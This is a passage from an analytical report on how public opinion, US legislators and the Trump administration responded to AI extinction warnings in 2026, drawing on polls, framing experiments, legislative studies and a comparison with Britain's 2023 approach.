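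| Support for subsidies for AI-controlled heating and cooling | +15.4* | −6.3* |
| Planned use of chatbots | −0.6 | −9.3* |

The negative text changed beliefs about the environment by 29 points but support for regulation by only five. People who read nothing already supported stricter rules fairly strongly, at 41.7, and their reasons may have had little to do with electricity. The result for regulation is also fragile. Brodeur and colleagues used a one-sided test, which is legitimate for a prediction made in advance but more lenient than a two-sided test, under which the result would have narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance. The fall in support for subsidies is not statistically significant without adjustments for the participants' characteristics.

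The negative text also changed views of AI's effect on humanity, while the positive text did not. Bad news about one part of AI may change how people see the rest. The texts' subjects could also explain the result, since the positive one was about buildings and the negative one about AI in general. This difference also limits what the experiment shows about framing, because the two groups learned different facts about different technologies. Participants answered straight after reading, so the effects may have faded within days.

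### Choosing between kinds of regulation

Large majorities support AI rules when pollsters ask about them one at a time. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% supported independent safety standards even if they slowed development. Such questions show little about which rules people would choose if they could not have them all.

For *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. Respondents read about the benefits and risks of AI at work, in policing or in war, then compared pairs of invented proposals. Each proposal put either safety or innovation first, gave authority to governments or technology firms, and worked at the national or international level. The researchers combined these features at random, so a preference for one feature shows up as a difference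 in how often people chose the proposals that contained it.

Putting safety first raised the chance that people would choose a proposal by 12 percentage points, from roughly 44% to 56%. The preferences for governments over firms and for international over national rules were only about a quarter as large. People rated even the less popular options above the middle of the scale, so most would apparently accept some regulation rather than none.

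The preference for safety appeared in every country, though in China it was not statistically significant. Other preferences varied more by country. Brazilians slightly favoured self-regulation by firms, Chinese respondents favoured national rules, and Americans had no clear preference between national and international rules. Left-right ideology did not affect these choices, but people who thought AI risky or unpredictable favoured safety more strongly.

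Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that governments, particularly the American one, are out of step with their citizens. That reasonably describes average preferences, but even with a gap of 12 points, people chose the proposal that put innovation first in over two-fifths of cases. Respondents also did not have to give anything up when they chose. Because "safety" in the study covered work, policing and war, the result does not show how many respondents wanted rules specifically against extinction.

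### Before and after September 2026

To show that the warnings of September 2026 changed opinion, pollsters would need to have asked the same question before and after them. Our World in Data's *Data update* notes that comparable long-run data on attitudes to AI is rare. YouGov's question about extinction is one of the few that go back several years. In YouGov's 2023 poll, 46% of Americans were concerned that AI would end the human race. In late 2024, the figure was 36%, according to MarketingProfs. Concern therefore fell before it rose again.

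The share of liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% by September 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. The table compares the gap between liberals and conservatives with others. The two rows about AI ending humanity compare liberals with conservatives, and the rest compare Democrats with Republicans.

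| Survey | Statement | Left | Right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, 2023 | Concerned that AI will end humanity | 42% | 45% | −3 |
| YouGov, by March 2026 | Concerned that "a technology" will end humanity | 46% | 37% | +9 |
| YouGov, September 2026 | Concerned that AI will end humanity | 61% | 44% | +17 |
| YouGov, 18–21 September 2026 | The risks of AI are very serious | 53% | 29% | +24 |
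| AP-NORC, 24–28 September 2026 | AI is developing too fast | 76% | 54% | +22 |

The gap on extinction clearly grew after 2023. Some of it had probably opened before Coxon resigned, since YouGov had already found a nine-point difference in the spring when it asked about technology in general. People often take their views on unfamiliar subjects from politicians they support, so Trump's opposition to a slowdown may have contributed, but the figures do not show whether it did.

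Democrats and Republicans still agree on some policies. Labow reports that they were about equally likely to want the government to keep AI under human control and protect workers. In the same poll, 39% trusted neither party on AI, while 23% trusted the Democrats more and 21% trusted the Republicans more.

The evidence for a sudden change in belief is mixed. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), which reports on the poll of 18–21 September, describes rising concern in its title. But when Quinnipiac asked in both March and September whether AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives, the answers hardly changed, and in September 53% expected more harm than good. People may have become more worried about human survival without expecting their own daily lives to get worse.

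Concern about jobs was growing anyway. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reported that the share of workers who worry that technology could make their jobs obsolete had risen from 20% to 27% in a year. Gallup published this a week after Coxon's resignation, so most of that year had passed before the resignation.

Salience is even harder to compare. In June, 6% of voters put AI in their top two issues. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reports that 35% of adults in AP-NORC's survey of 8–12 October named AI among the most important issues for their vote. The October survey let people name many issues, so the two figures don't establish a sixfold increase. The shares for the economy, the cost of living, health care, the Iran war and AI add up to 337%, which means the average respondent named more than three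 of these five.

AI came last of the five, 50 points behind the economy. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reports a similar result from Gallup's October poll of registered voters, with the economy, health care and the Iran war in the lead. In that poll, 30% called data centre construction extremely important to their vote, compared with 47% for the situation in Iran. Democrats rated most issues as more important than Republicans did, so a party gap in how important voters consider AI would not by itself show that AI had become a partisan issue.

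It is unclear whether the alarm lasted. Gallup finished its survey on 19 October, less than six weeks after Coxon resigned, and the October questions were about voting priorities. People's priorities can return to normal while their beliefs stay changed, or the reverse.

### What people infer when experts disagree

People who follow the debate soon learn that experts such as Hinton and LeCun disagree about the risk of extinction. They might conclude that nobody knows, that one side is biased, or that the danger cannot be serious if so many experts dismiss it. In a 2017 study of scientific disputes in general, Nathan Dieckmann and colleagues found that some people attribute the disputes to bias or incompetence, and others to the world being complex and partly random.

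Most experiments on the effects of expert agreement are about climate change, so they are only indirect evidence about AI. Bojana Večkalov and colleagues (2024) told people in 27 countries that nearly all climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change. Among 10,527 participants, estimates of the scientific consensus became more accurate by 0.47 standard deviations, but belief in climate change rose by 0.1 at most and worry by 0.05. The message did not directly increase support for public action. As in Brodeur's experiment, the effect was smaller the further the outcome was from the message.

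Expert disagreement may affect the public more than expert agreement. Michaël Aklin and Johannes Urpelainen (2014) found that even modest dissent among scientists reduced Americans' support for environmental policy. Derek Koehler (2016) showed participants how a panel of economists had voted on a set of questions. Some participants saw only the number of economists on each side, while others also read one comment from each side. The comments made people worse at distinguishing issues on which the economists largely agreed from those on which they were divided.

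A debate between Hinton and LeCun may distort opinion because viewers see one person who is terrified and another who is unworried, and will not learn that many experts are in between. The median researcher in the AI Impacts survey gave extinction a 5% chance. A two-sided debate on climate change distorts opinion differently, by hiding a consensus that does not exist among AI researchers.

Public disagreement about whether AI might cause human extinction could make people less receptive to undisputed advice, such as advice about fraud with cloned voices. In an experiment by Rebekah Nagler and colleagues (2022), people who had read conflicting health news were later less receptive to unrelated advice on which experts agree. The effect may not carry over to AI, because health advice is about people's own habits, while most AI warnings are about what governments should do.

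The more direct evidence about AI suggests that uncertainty may increase support for caution. In Lundgren and Tallberg's study, people who considered AI's effects unpredictable favoured safety over innovation more strongly than others. If disagreement among experts makes AI seem unpredictable, it could strengthen demands for regulation, the opposite of what Aklin and Urpelainen found for the environment. But Lundgren and Tallberg's finding is a correlation, and people who already dislike AI may be more inclined to call it unpredictable.

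Which experts the public trusts also matters. Brodeur and colleagues found that a message had almost the same effect whether it was credited to a scientist or to the news, though their participants never saw two scientists disagree. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% of respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Many people may therefore discount a warning from Amodei or a reassurance from another executive before considering how the two conflict.

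## What policymakers take from the debate

Legislators read the same headlines as everyone else, but they also get emails, briefings and visits from people who want particular laws. A warning about AI may catch a legislator's attention, change what they say in public, or change how they vote. Researchers have mostly measured attention and public statements, and the main studies used data from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

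### What makes a legislator click

Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*, tested whether stories attract legislators' attention as effectively as expertise does. In late 2021, they worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices. Each office received one of six messages, chosen at random, with an invitation to an online seminar that December.

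Two of the messages told a story, two offered expert information with a fact sheet, and two only described the think tank and linked to its website. Each pair had one version about economic and international competition and one about ethics. One story was about the growing rivalry with China, and the other was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of a facial recognition error.

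The researchers recorded whether anyone in the office clicked on a link, registered for the seminar or attended it. Compared with the plain description of the think tank, expert information raised engagement by 28% and stories raised it by 34%. The difference between stories and expert information was too small to distinguish from chance. These are relative increases, so if a hypothetical 10 in 100 offices had responded to the plain description, about 13 would have responded to either of the others. Messages about ethics did as well as messages about competition. Engagement was higher in legislatures with more staff and longer sessions, and in states that had not yet passed laws on AI.

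In an article for the London School of Economics, Schiff and Schiff call stories "just as persuasive as expert information", but they measured clicks, which are weak evidence of persuasion. An aide may have clicked instead of the legislator. Someone may open a story about China because they already worry about China, or to learn what the other side is telling colleagues. The plain message also linked to an organisation's website, which is less tempting than the story of a wrongful arrest. Nobody asked the legislators what they believed afterwards or checked how they voted, and two frames that attract equal attention could still lead to very different bills.

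The experiment does show that legislators can respond to stories even when the subject is technical. But it may matter who tells the story. Penn State's *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers’ attention* describes tests in which messages seemed to do worse when the sender told someone else's story, perhaps because it came across as inauthentic. The think tank told Williams's story for him, so this problem evidently doesn't always arise.

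In the Niskanen Center's *policymakers follow informed expertise*, Adam Zelizer describes a stronger measure that he used in a Southern state legislature. He prepared briefings on 16 real bills, met about 75 legislators, and briefed each on four bills chosen at random to see whether the briefings changed their positions. The Niskanen Center, a think tank, presents the work as an optimistic account of lawmakers. An equivalent test for AI would involve briefing legislators on particular AI bills and tracking what they did with those bills.

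### Whose posts Congress echoed

*Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (Schiff, 2024) examines whether politicians talk more about AI when the public does. Schiff studied three sources from 2017 to 2019: 4.9 million public Twitter messages with the hashtag #AI, 1,477 messages about AI from members of Congress, and 5,773 articles in The New York Times. He used keyword lists to identify three frames: innovation and the economy, ethics, and competition with other countries. A message could contain several frames or none.

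Schiff then counted the messages for each week. Two such counts can rise together simply because both are growing, so he used a standard time-series method, called ARIMA, that allows for trends and for the way one week's count depends on earlier ones. In simplified form:

congressional messages in week t = a + b × public messages in week t + eₜ

Here b is the connection between the two counts, and eₜ is everything else, which can carry over from week to week. The table shows how much congressional messages increased in a week when public messages were one standard deviation higher. The p-value is the probability of a result at least this strong if there were no connection.

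| Subject | Share of public messages | Share of congressional messages | Increase in congressional messages | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI in general | 100% | 100% | 22.4% | 0.003 |
| Innovation | 19% | 28% | 20.2% | 0.015 |
| Ethics | 5% | 28% | 13.1% | 0.149 |
| Competition | 4% | 13% | 3.7% | 0.733 |

The 22.4% increase is only about 1.5 extra messages a week from all of Congress. Congress's effect on the public was about 2%. Because a same-week connection cannot show which group's attention changed first, Schiff also used a method that predicts each group's count from all three groups' counts in the previous two weeks. It gave the same pattern, and public attention accounted for 9–10% of the variation in Congress's attention.

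Schiff concludes that the public led Congress only on AI in general and on its economic side. The result for ethics is less clear, because an estimate of 13% that is not statistically significant may not differ from one of 20% that is. Schiff accepts that the public may have had some influence on ethics.

Congress took up the ethics of AI, but apparently not from members of the public who tagged their posts #AI. Ethics rose from almost nothing to about half of congressional messages on AI in three years, but only from 5–6% to 8% of public messages. Campaigners, academics or journalists may have had more influence. People who use the #AI tag are also an unrepresentative sample of the public, probably with more enthusiasts and fewer worriers than the population. An outside event, such as a scandal, could have prompted both groups to post.

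Neither this study nor the email experiment included extinction as a frame. Schiff notes that a frame about AI safety has since become more popular. His estimates therefore cannot show how much Jacob Coxon's thread influenced Congress in 2026, when AI was far more familiar and X had changed.

### How AI became a party issue

In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff examined why Republicans and Democrats often agreed about AI at first. In December 2021 they invited 7,355 state legislators to take a survey, and 129 (about 2%) did. They also studied four AI laws that states passed between 2019 and 2022.

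Democrats and Republicans gave similar answers to general questions. Asked to choose between two statements, 76% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans chose the one that described AI's social and ethical risks as a major concern. They differed more on questions tied to older disputes. For example, 51% of Democrats but only 18% of Republicans thought the risks of police use of AI outweighed its benefits, and 67% of Democrats favored formal government regulation, compared with 38% of Republicans.

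Only about 43 Democrats answered, so their percentages could be off by around 15 points by chance alone. The large gaps are probably real, but there could also be moderate gaps where the groups appear to agree.

One of the four laws, passed in Idaho in 2019, concerned software that predicts whether a defendant is safe to release before trial. Its supporters first argued that such software could be racially biased, but some legislators denied that there was a problem. The sponsor, a Republican, then stressed that nobody could see how the software weighed each factor. This change of argument won votes, but it meant giving up part of the remedy. Legislators removed a requirement to show that the software was free of bias, kept the one for public access to its workings, and passed the bill unanimously.

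A trade group for bail insurers also helped draft the Idaho bill. Its members would lose business if software led courts to release more people without bail. This is another alliance of bootleggers and Baptists, in which an industry threatened by AI wanted more regulation of it.

In Illinois, both parties supported a 2019 law that made employers tell applicants when AI would assess their video interviews. Two years later, some Republicans voted against an amendment that required certain employers to report applicants' race. In Colorado, a 2021 bill about discrimination by insurers' algorithms passed on party lines, after insurance associations testified on one side and civil rights and consumer groups on the other. A 2022 Colorado bill on facial recognition won some Republican votes, although it was stricter. Six academics supported it, the companies that use AI did not unite against it,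 and it covered schools as well as the police.

Jacobson and colleagues conclude that party conflict depends on how people define the problem, which policy tool they propose, who takes part, and which existing policy area the issue falls under. Politicians and lobbyists can choose the most favourable area, a tactic the researchers call "subsystem shopping". The researchers also warn that early agreement may be shallow, since a Republican may accept a disclosure rule to avoid anything stronger while a Democrat accepts it as a first step.

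Four cases that differ in many ways cannot show which difference mattered most. The researchers also chose only bills that became law, so they could not examine bills that failed because of party conflict.

### Where officials get expert advice

Few members of Congress can judge claims about alignment themselves. Samuel Hammond, who works at a conservative-leaning think tank, says congressional staff come to him with little more than "my boss wants to do something on AI". Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap* reports that company-sponsored briefings fill much of that knowledge gap. Anthropic and OpenAI together spent $6 million on lobbying in the previous year, while Google spent $16.5 million and Meta spent $26 million, though the larger companies lobby on many subjects besides AI.

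From 1972, Congress got advice from its own Office of Technology Assessment, which wrote about 750 reports at the request of committee heads. A board of a dozen legislators, balanced between the parties, oversaw the office. Republicans abolished it in the 1990s as part of a drive for smaller government, when it cost $22 million a year, or about $45 million in today's money. A team at the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending, took over part of the work in 2019 and has grown from 49 people to more than 100. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute calls the team "better than nothing" but not a full replacement.

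Fellowships also place people with technical knowledge in congressional offices. Some critics object that the programmes have links to the technology industry, and the people they place may bring a particular way of framing AI risk as well as expertise. A legislator who asks only how to prevent a loss of control may never hear that some people dispute the premise. Advice from a permanent office would have this problem too, but a bipartisan board could at least object to a one-sided report.

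Germany kept its equivalent of the US Office of Technology Assessment. The German parliament had a study of generative AI within about six months of ChatGPT's release, according to Transformer. That speed matters because politicians may otherwise take a position before anyone independent has explained the subject.

In the survey by Jacobson and colleagues, Republican legislators ranked private companies much higher as a source of advice than Democratic legislators did. But on ethical and social questions, both parties ranked academics second on average out of seven groups. Some legislators might therefore take a warning from Yoshua Bengio seriously but dismiss the same words from a campaign group or a company, although the survey did not test this.

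### The first reactions in September 2026

Coxon's thread appeared on the evening of 8 September. Solender reported that by 11 September dozens of members of Congress, most of them Democrats, had called for urgent action. Bernie Sanders, an independent senator on the left, said he and Representative Greg Casar would soon introduce a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Representative Ted Lieu promoted an existing bipartisan bill that would require a "kill switch" in AI systems. Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican, wanted a special session of Congress.

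On the talk show The View, Senator Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, pointed to legislation on AI's "catastrophic risks", according to Reuters' *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules after Anthropic researchers warn* (2026). This was a change of emphasis for Cruz, who had spent much of the previous year trying to stop states from regulating AI. The Senate had rejected that plan by 99 votes to 1.

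Cruz's aim may not have changed. He was negotiating a bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) described a proposed "duty of care", under which the commerce secretary could demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reported that the draft would also override state AI laws and let the government block unsafe models. A senator could support it out of fear of a catastrophe, dislike of state rules, or both. Sanders had adopted both the warning and the remedy of those who warn about extinction, while Cruz combined a version of their warning with a remedy he already wanted.

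These talks must have begun before Coxon's thread, because on 10 September, less than two days after it, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators might introduce a bill the following week. The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) nevertheless credited the resignation with uniting three senators behind the legislation, and called Cruz a co-sponsor although nobody had introduced the bill. The thread may have made the talks more urgent, but it also drew attention to what the senators disagreed about. On 11 September, Gold (2026) reported in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* that there was a dispute over how far the bill should go, and public criticism from Maria Cantwell, the committee's leading Democrat.

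Not everyone in Congress was alarmed. One senior Democrat told Solender anonymously that Coxon was wrong and that extreme predictions usually damage the credibility of those who make them. The Democrat also supported a special committee on AI, because then their own staff wouldn't have to learn the subject.

### Trump's "hoax" posts

On 12 September Dario Amodei called for AI companies to slow down, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk echoed him. Two days later President Trump published six posts on Truth Social dismissing the danger. RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster': Trump rejects AI danger warnings* (2026) quotes him calling the idea that AI will destroy the world a hoax "even wilder" than the Russia investigation or the "Global Warming Scam". He accused Amodei of pretending to be a "perfect little angel", called opponents of AI and data centres traitors, and wrote that the only guardrail AI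 needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He also argued that the United States must not lose the race with China.

Calling AI risk a "hoax" accuses someone of spreading a story they know is false. The word does not fit Amodei, who discussed the danger in 2013, long before he had a company to promote. The argument about China, by contrast, is a reason not to slow down even if the danger is real, and critics have to answer it with evidence about what China would do. Trump claimed that Xi Jinping had recently declared that China would not hinder AI, but Stan (2026), in *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears*, notes that Trump gave no source.

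Trump also asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that "will drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". He meant this as a reason for suspicion, but it could equally be a reason to listen, since people seldom ask for rules that would ruin them unless they are worried. His claim also appears to conflict with David Sacks's charge that the rules would protect the big companies. Both can be true only if weak rules would help those companies and strict ones would ruin them, in which case the argument depends on which rules a bill contains.

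Basu argues that Trump translated a complicated debate into the language he uses for his other political enemies. His supporters can then tell which side to take without studying AI. The study of state laws did not examine this route to party conflict. Extinction has no obvious link to race, policing or any other old dispute, so by that study's reasoning the issue might have stayed bipartisan for longer. Trump created a link himself by placing extinction beside climate change and his impeachments.

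Vice President JD Vance and the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, supported him. The posts may have discouraged other Republicans from backing a bill, but they cannot have caused the original disagreement in the Senate, because reporters had described it three days earlier. Polls in the spring had also found a gap between the parties on extinction risk.

### From stalled talks to Amodei's plan

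The Senate talks had stalled by 29 September. Cruz told Everett and Gold (*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026) that the two sides had no agreement and that the committee could not take up a bill until after the November election. That would leave only the "lame duck" weeks before the new Congress takes office.

By early October Trump had also ordered federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence". Researchers normally use that term for a future system far more capable than people, and many warnings are only about such a system. Applying the term to today's chatbots makes those warnings harder to state. For example, Sanders's proposal to ban superintelligence could now sound like a proposal to ban ChatGPT.

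Bernie Moreno, a Republican senator from Ohio, used the new term throughout a letter to Amodei on 5 October. *‘Panic-inducing’: Bernie Moreno takes on Anthropic’s Dario Amodei* (Stan, 2026) reports that Moreno quoted Coxon, Evan Hubinger and Amodei accurately enough to convey how worried they were. But he treated their statements as the problem and accused Amodei of wanting to "wreak havoc" on public discussion. He asked how Amodei could invite Americans to invest in Anthropic while warning that its product might lead to their extinction. That is a fair question about Anthropic's conduct, but it does not affect whether the warning is true.

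Two days later Cantwell published principles for a law that would give the federal government a role in testing AI, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). On the same day a House Democrat released a draft bill to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue its developers, as Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reported. Sacks has reportedly said he prefers liability to government approvals, so the two parties might find some common ground on liability.

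In November Amodei published his more detailed plan for a law, which included audits and a waiting period. Sacks objected to the cost for small companies. Some safety advocates had already called an earlier draft from Anthropic too weak. Amodei therefore faced some critics who thought his company wanted too much regulation and others who thought it wanted too little.

### What changed in speech and in law

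Politicians' language changed within days, but Axios counted no new laws in the eleven weeks from Amodei's September essay to the end of November. The table shows how far the main proposals in Congress had progressed when reporters described them. It includes an earlier House draft, which Roll Call covered in June in *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

| Proposal | Main idea | Stage |
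|---|---|---|
| Obernolte and Trahan, June | Federal rules for the most advanced models; override state laws for three years | Draft |
| Lieu and Moran | Compulsory kill switch | Bill introduced |
| Sanders and Casar, September | Pause advanced AI; ban superintelligence | Announced |
| Cruz and Klobuchar, September | Duty of care; power to block unsafe models; override state laws | Talks stalled |
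| Cantwell, October | Federal testing | Principles |
| House Democrat, October | Easier lawsuits against developers | Draft |

A politician risks little by announcing a bill, and the announcement can satisfy worried voters even if the bill has no chance of passing. It is therefore weaker evidence of conviction than a vote that annoys donors or a party leader. Cruz's willingness to negotiate with a Democrat was somewhat stronger evidence, although he stood to gain a limit on state laws in return.

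The lack of a law is also weak evidence that the warnings failed. The News International notes that one recent Congress considered more than 150 AI bills and passed none. If Congress almost never passes AI laws, eleven weeks without one would be expected whether or not its members had changed their minds. The House also had only four meeting days left before the election when Solender reported on its members' alarm. Many Democrats spoke of acting in 2027 if they won a majority, and in November they gained more than enough House seats for one. Their first months in control will be a better test, though Trump could veto whatever they pass.

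### Britain in 2023

Britain is a useful comparison because its prime minister took the warnings seriously. In March 2023 Rishi Sunak's government published a plan for AI that relied on existing regulators and proposed no new law. In May Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and the official statement afterwards mentioned existential threats. In June he announced the AI Safety Summit. In an October speech he warned that humanity might, in the most extreme case, lose control of AI, but added that Britain would not rush to regulate.

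Sunak's government put £100 million into a taskforce on the most capable models, which became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023. The institute tests models and hires technical experts, and Transformer reports that the government exempted it from the usual limits on civil service pay. It gives British officials advice that does not depend on company briefings.

The institute's mission was easier to change than a law would have been. In February 2025 the next government renamed it the AI Security Institute and said that it would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The government had promised in July 2024 to legislate on the most powerful models but had not introduced a bill by the end of 2025. Both governments had large majorities in Parliament, and neither called the danger a hoax. Trump's opposition therefore does not fully explain why warnings in the United States led to so little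 legislation.
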